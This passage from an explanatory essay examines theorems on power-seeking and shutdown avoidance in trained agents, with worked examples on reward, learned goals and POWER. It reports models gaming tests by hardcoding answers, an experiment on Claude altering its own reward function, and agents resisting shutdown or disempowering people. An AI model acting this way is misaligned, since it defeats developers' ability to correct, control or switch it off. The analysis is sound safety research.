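| Choose the highest utility | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
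| Choose at random among utilities of at least 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Choose entirely at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always shut down | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first four rules give the same average because none of them treats an outcome differently because of its name. Across all six orders, these rules choose each outcome a third of the time. Two of the three outcomes avoid shutdown, so two-thirds of the choices do. That share would be larger if there were more ways to stay on. The last rule singles out shutdown by name and ignores the utilities, so permuting them has no effect.

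A trained network can be retargetable too, if a different reward during training would have made it behave differently. Turner and Tadepalli apply their results to agents trained by reinforcement learning under certain modelling assumptions, and illustrate them with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. This improves on the 2021 theorems because the results don't require the network to have found the best policy.

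However, the result still weights every permutation of the parameter equally, whereas developers choose training rewards deliberately. A careless choice can produce a power-seeking agent, but the same flexibility lets developers train an agent to accept shutdown, if the agent learns what they intended.

### What reward does during training

Whether it does depends on how reward affects the network. Turner's essay on reward is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's numbers directly according to the rewards its actions receive. In the simplest version, after the network takes action $a$ in state $s$ and receives reward $r$, its numbers $\theta$ change by

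$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The last factor is the direction of change that would most increase the probability of the action just taken. The learning rate $\alpha$, a small number the engineer chooses, and the reward $r$ together set the size of the step.

Suppose a network has a single number $\theta$ and goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 50% at $\theta=0$. It goes right and receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of $\alpha=0.1$, $\theta$ rises to 0.05 and the probability of going right to 51.2%. A reward of 10 would have raised $\theta$ to 0.5 and the probability to 62.2%. Keeping the reward at 1 and using a learning rate of 1 would have had the same effect.

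Turner therefore compares reward to a learning rate that varies across training data. Reward is what the agent is trying to obtain in the POWER formula, but in the update rule it determines how strongly a past action affects the network. Engineers can remove the reward after training, and the network will go on acting as it has learned to.

A network may still learn to want reward, but Turner argues that concluding it has requires evidence. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza might have learned to want the reward, or it might have learned to like pizza. The first agent might skip the pizza if it could get the reward without it, but both would do well in training if eating the pizza was the only way to get the reward.

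Thorstad describes another way an agent's goals can differ from the reward it was trained on. In a simple game, an agent learned to open chests with keys. In new levels with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Calculating POWER from the chest reward would be misleading for this agent. A room full of keys with no chests has no value under that reward, but the agent will choose to stay there.

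The pseudonymous writer gwern objected that reward is the target of many reinforcement-learning algorithms, and the dispute prompted the online question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. One of his examples was AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching through possible moves and using a neural network to evaluate the resulting positions. If the search goes deep enough, it reaches actual wins and losses, so errors in the network's evaluations matter less. The program will then give up pieces or territory whenever that improves its chance of winning.

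Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's guidance comes from the network's learned judgements, so the system as a whole might pursue things that accompanied reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces, rather than the reward signal itself. In September 2023 he added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* limiting it to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment. A program that uses known rules to search for actions that earn a known reward is much closer to the agents in the POWER theorems, a point acknowledged in the footnote about chess. Turner's essay still applies to language models because developers usually train them with policy-gradient methods.

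Turner later defended the essay against the impression that newer language models had refuted it. People often say that these models "hack" their reward, for example by writing code that contains the answers to a test instead of solving the problem. He classifies this as finding an unintended solution, which doesn't require any interest in the reward signal. He also points to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its Claude model step by step towards altering its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

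The experiment is evidence against a strong general tendency to tamper with reward, at least in that set-up. It doesn't show why a model acted as it did in the other trials, and Turner accepts that different motives can produce the same behaviour. He also considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so the later training can strengthen any thoughts they have about it. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a model into a reward optimizer.

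If Turner is wrong and trained networks do pursue reward, POWER calculated over a range of task rewards would still be the wrong measure. A network trained to sort parcels and one trained to write code would have the same kind of goal, a high reward signal, despite their different training rewards. The relevant measure would be how well an agent can control that signal from each situation.

### Goals that training produces

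Even perfect knowledge of the rewards that developers use would leave the distribution of learned goals uncertain. If developers train on reward function $R$ with probability $\Pr(R)$, the probability that an agent ends up with goal $G$ is

$$\Pr(G)=\sum_R \Pr(R)\,\Pr(G\mid\text{training on }R)$$

A POWER calculation that uses the developers' rewards directly assumes that training on $R$ always produces an agent with goal $R$.

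Suppose developers are equally likely to reward shutdown or the lower-right state, with a reward of 1 for the chosen state and 0 elsewhere. Under this reward distribution, both states have a POWER of 1/2. Suppose also that 40% of the agents trained to shut down come to value the upper-right state instead. Then 30% of all trained agents value shutdown, 50% value the lower-right state and 20% value the upper-right state. The shutdown state's POWER falls to 0.3 and the lower-right state's rises to 0.7. If instead 40% of the agents trained to go to the lower-right state came to value shutdown, the shutdown state's POWER would be 0.7 and the lower-right state's would be 0.3.

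Ngo raised a deeper version of this problem. He thought the space of goals that agents might learn could be very different from the space of reward functions. If training easily produces agents that follow rules but rarely produces agents that plan how to bring about outcomes, agents trained on almost any reward function could do well without learning to seek power. He also suggested that a network that starts with random weights might get stuck at a mediocre solution before it had anything like a goal. Turner agreed that what gradient-based training tends to produce is important, but treated it as a separate issue from whether the policies are optimal.

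One response is to keep only the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár take this approach in a 2023 theorem, which Thorstad counts among those that build on Turner and colleagues' model. The implications of this restriction for a new situation depend on how one weights the remaining goals.

A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose that a patient agent's goal assigns every state an independent uniform reward. In training, the agent had $m$ alternatives to shutdown and always shut down, so we keep only the goals that give shutdown a higher reward than all $m$ alternatives. After training, it gets access to $k$ new states where it could stay. The best of all $k+m+1$ states is equally likely to be any of them, and knowing that shutdown is the best of the old states doesn't change the chance that the best overall is new. The agent therefore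 avoids shutdown with probability

$$\frac{k}{k+m+1}$$

| Alternatives rejected in training | 1 new state | 10 new states | 100 new states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 9 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 99 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Training makes a large difference when the new situation offers few new states. When the new states far outnumber the alternatives the agent rejected in training, most of the remaining goals still favour avoiding shutdown. POWER changes in the same way. After the agent rejects nine alternatives, the shutdown state's POWER rises from 1/2 to 10/11, which equals the POWER of a place where the agent can choose among ten new states.

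This approach makes three substantial assumptions. The agent must have learned a goal that a reward function can describe, since otherwise there is no set of possible goals to restrict. It must also pursue that goal competently in a new situation. Finally, the analyst must assign a probability to each remaining goal, which the calculation above does by drawing an independent reward for every new state.

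Independence of the new rewards is the hardest of these assumptions to defend, because it means that training teaches the agent nothing about states it hasn't seen. People train networks precisely because they often apply what they have learned to new cases. Suppose that with probability $g$ the agent learns a general preference for shutting down on request. The chance that it avoids shutdown is then

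$$(1-g)\,\frac{k}{k+m+1}$$

At $g=0.9$ this is below 10% however many new states there are. Training could also teach the wrong general lesson. If the agent mostly earned reward by finishing tasks, it might learn to keep working whenever it can, and would then avoid shutdown more often than the table indicates. Whether this happens depends on how networks generalize, which we can't determine by counting the goals that fit the training data.

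### Ability to achieve goals and power over people

Even if an analyst had the right distribution of learned goals, a high POWER value would mean only that an agent could do well by those goals. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help many agents from the claim that they will pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that more money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

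An MDP can represent such concerns with a reward function that gives low rewards to states in which people have lost control. Suppose an agent can cooperate with people and choose among three final outcomes, or take control from them and choose among ten. With uniform IID rewards, taking control gives a POWER of 10/11 and cooperating gives 3/4. If every reward function subtracts $c$ from the reward of each outcome that involves taking control, cooperating gives more POWER once $c$ exceeds $7/44$, or about 0.16. A moderate concern for people's control is enough in this example, but the example gives no reason to expect that an agent will have it.

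Thorstad's examples of harmless goals include benefiting humanity, drinking green tea and saving the whales. An agent with any of these goals would want to be in a good position to achieve it. Whether that position comes at people's expense depends on the goal and the circumstances. He also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people could close off some of the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

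He makes a related complaint about the shutdown results. If an agent were already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop it, but the results give much less reason to think that it would try in the first place. Turner and colleagues conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources but don't prove it.

There is still some connection between an agent resisting shutdown and humanity losing control of its future. If an agent stops its developers from switching it off, they have lost control of it, which could matter a great deal if it runs something important. Losing control of one system is still far short of humanity losing control of its future, and how easily one could lead to the other depends on what the agent can do and what safeguards surround it.

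### Evidence from language models

Thorstad expects the goals of capable systems to generalize better than those of the key-collecting agent, because training on text from most areas of human knowledge covers a far wider range of situations. As a test, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

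This is good evidence that the model understood the unstated limits of the request. Simple agents that pursue a badly specified reward often don't show this understanding. But the conversation tested what the model wrote when someone described a terrible plan and asked for its opinion. An agent working on a long task with access to tools has to notice the harm without being asked, and give up progress on its task to avoid it. Thorstad notes that the model he used was far from the best available.

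Estimating POWER requires a fully specified MDP and a distribution of goals, so neither this conversation nor Anthropic's experiment on reward tampering estimates it. Researchers can build a small simulated environment that meets this requirement, but the POWER values would then describe the environment and the assumed goals. They would be the same for any model placed in it, unless the researchers used the variant of POWER for imperfect agents and measured each model's performance.

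A test of shutdown avoidance measures how often a model prevents people from switching it off. This rate resembles optimality probability, but is based on the model's actual choices rather than optimal ones. A high rate could come from planning, if the model works out that it can't finish its task after shutdown. It could also come from a habit of completing tasks, or from imitating stories in which machines resist being switched off. The theorems cover only choices that depend on what the agent can achieve afterwards.

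Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model many different goals and varying only the number of final outcomes it could still bring about if it stayed on. For a patient optimal agent with IID rewards, the chance of avoiding shutdown would rise from 1/2 with one alternative outcome to 10/11 with ten. A model acting from habit would avoid shutdown about equally often in both cases. Even a clear rise would apply only to the goals the researchers assigned, and the model might have learned other goals in training.
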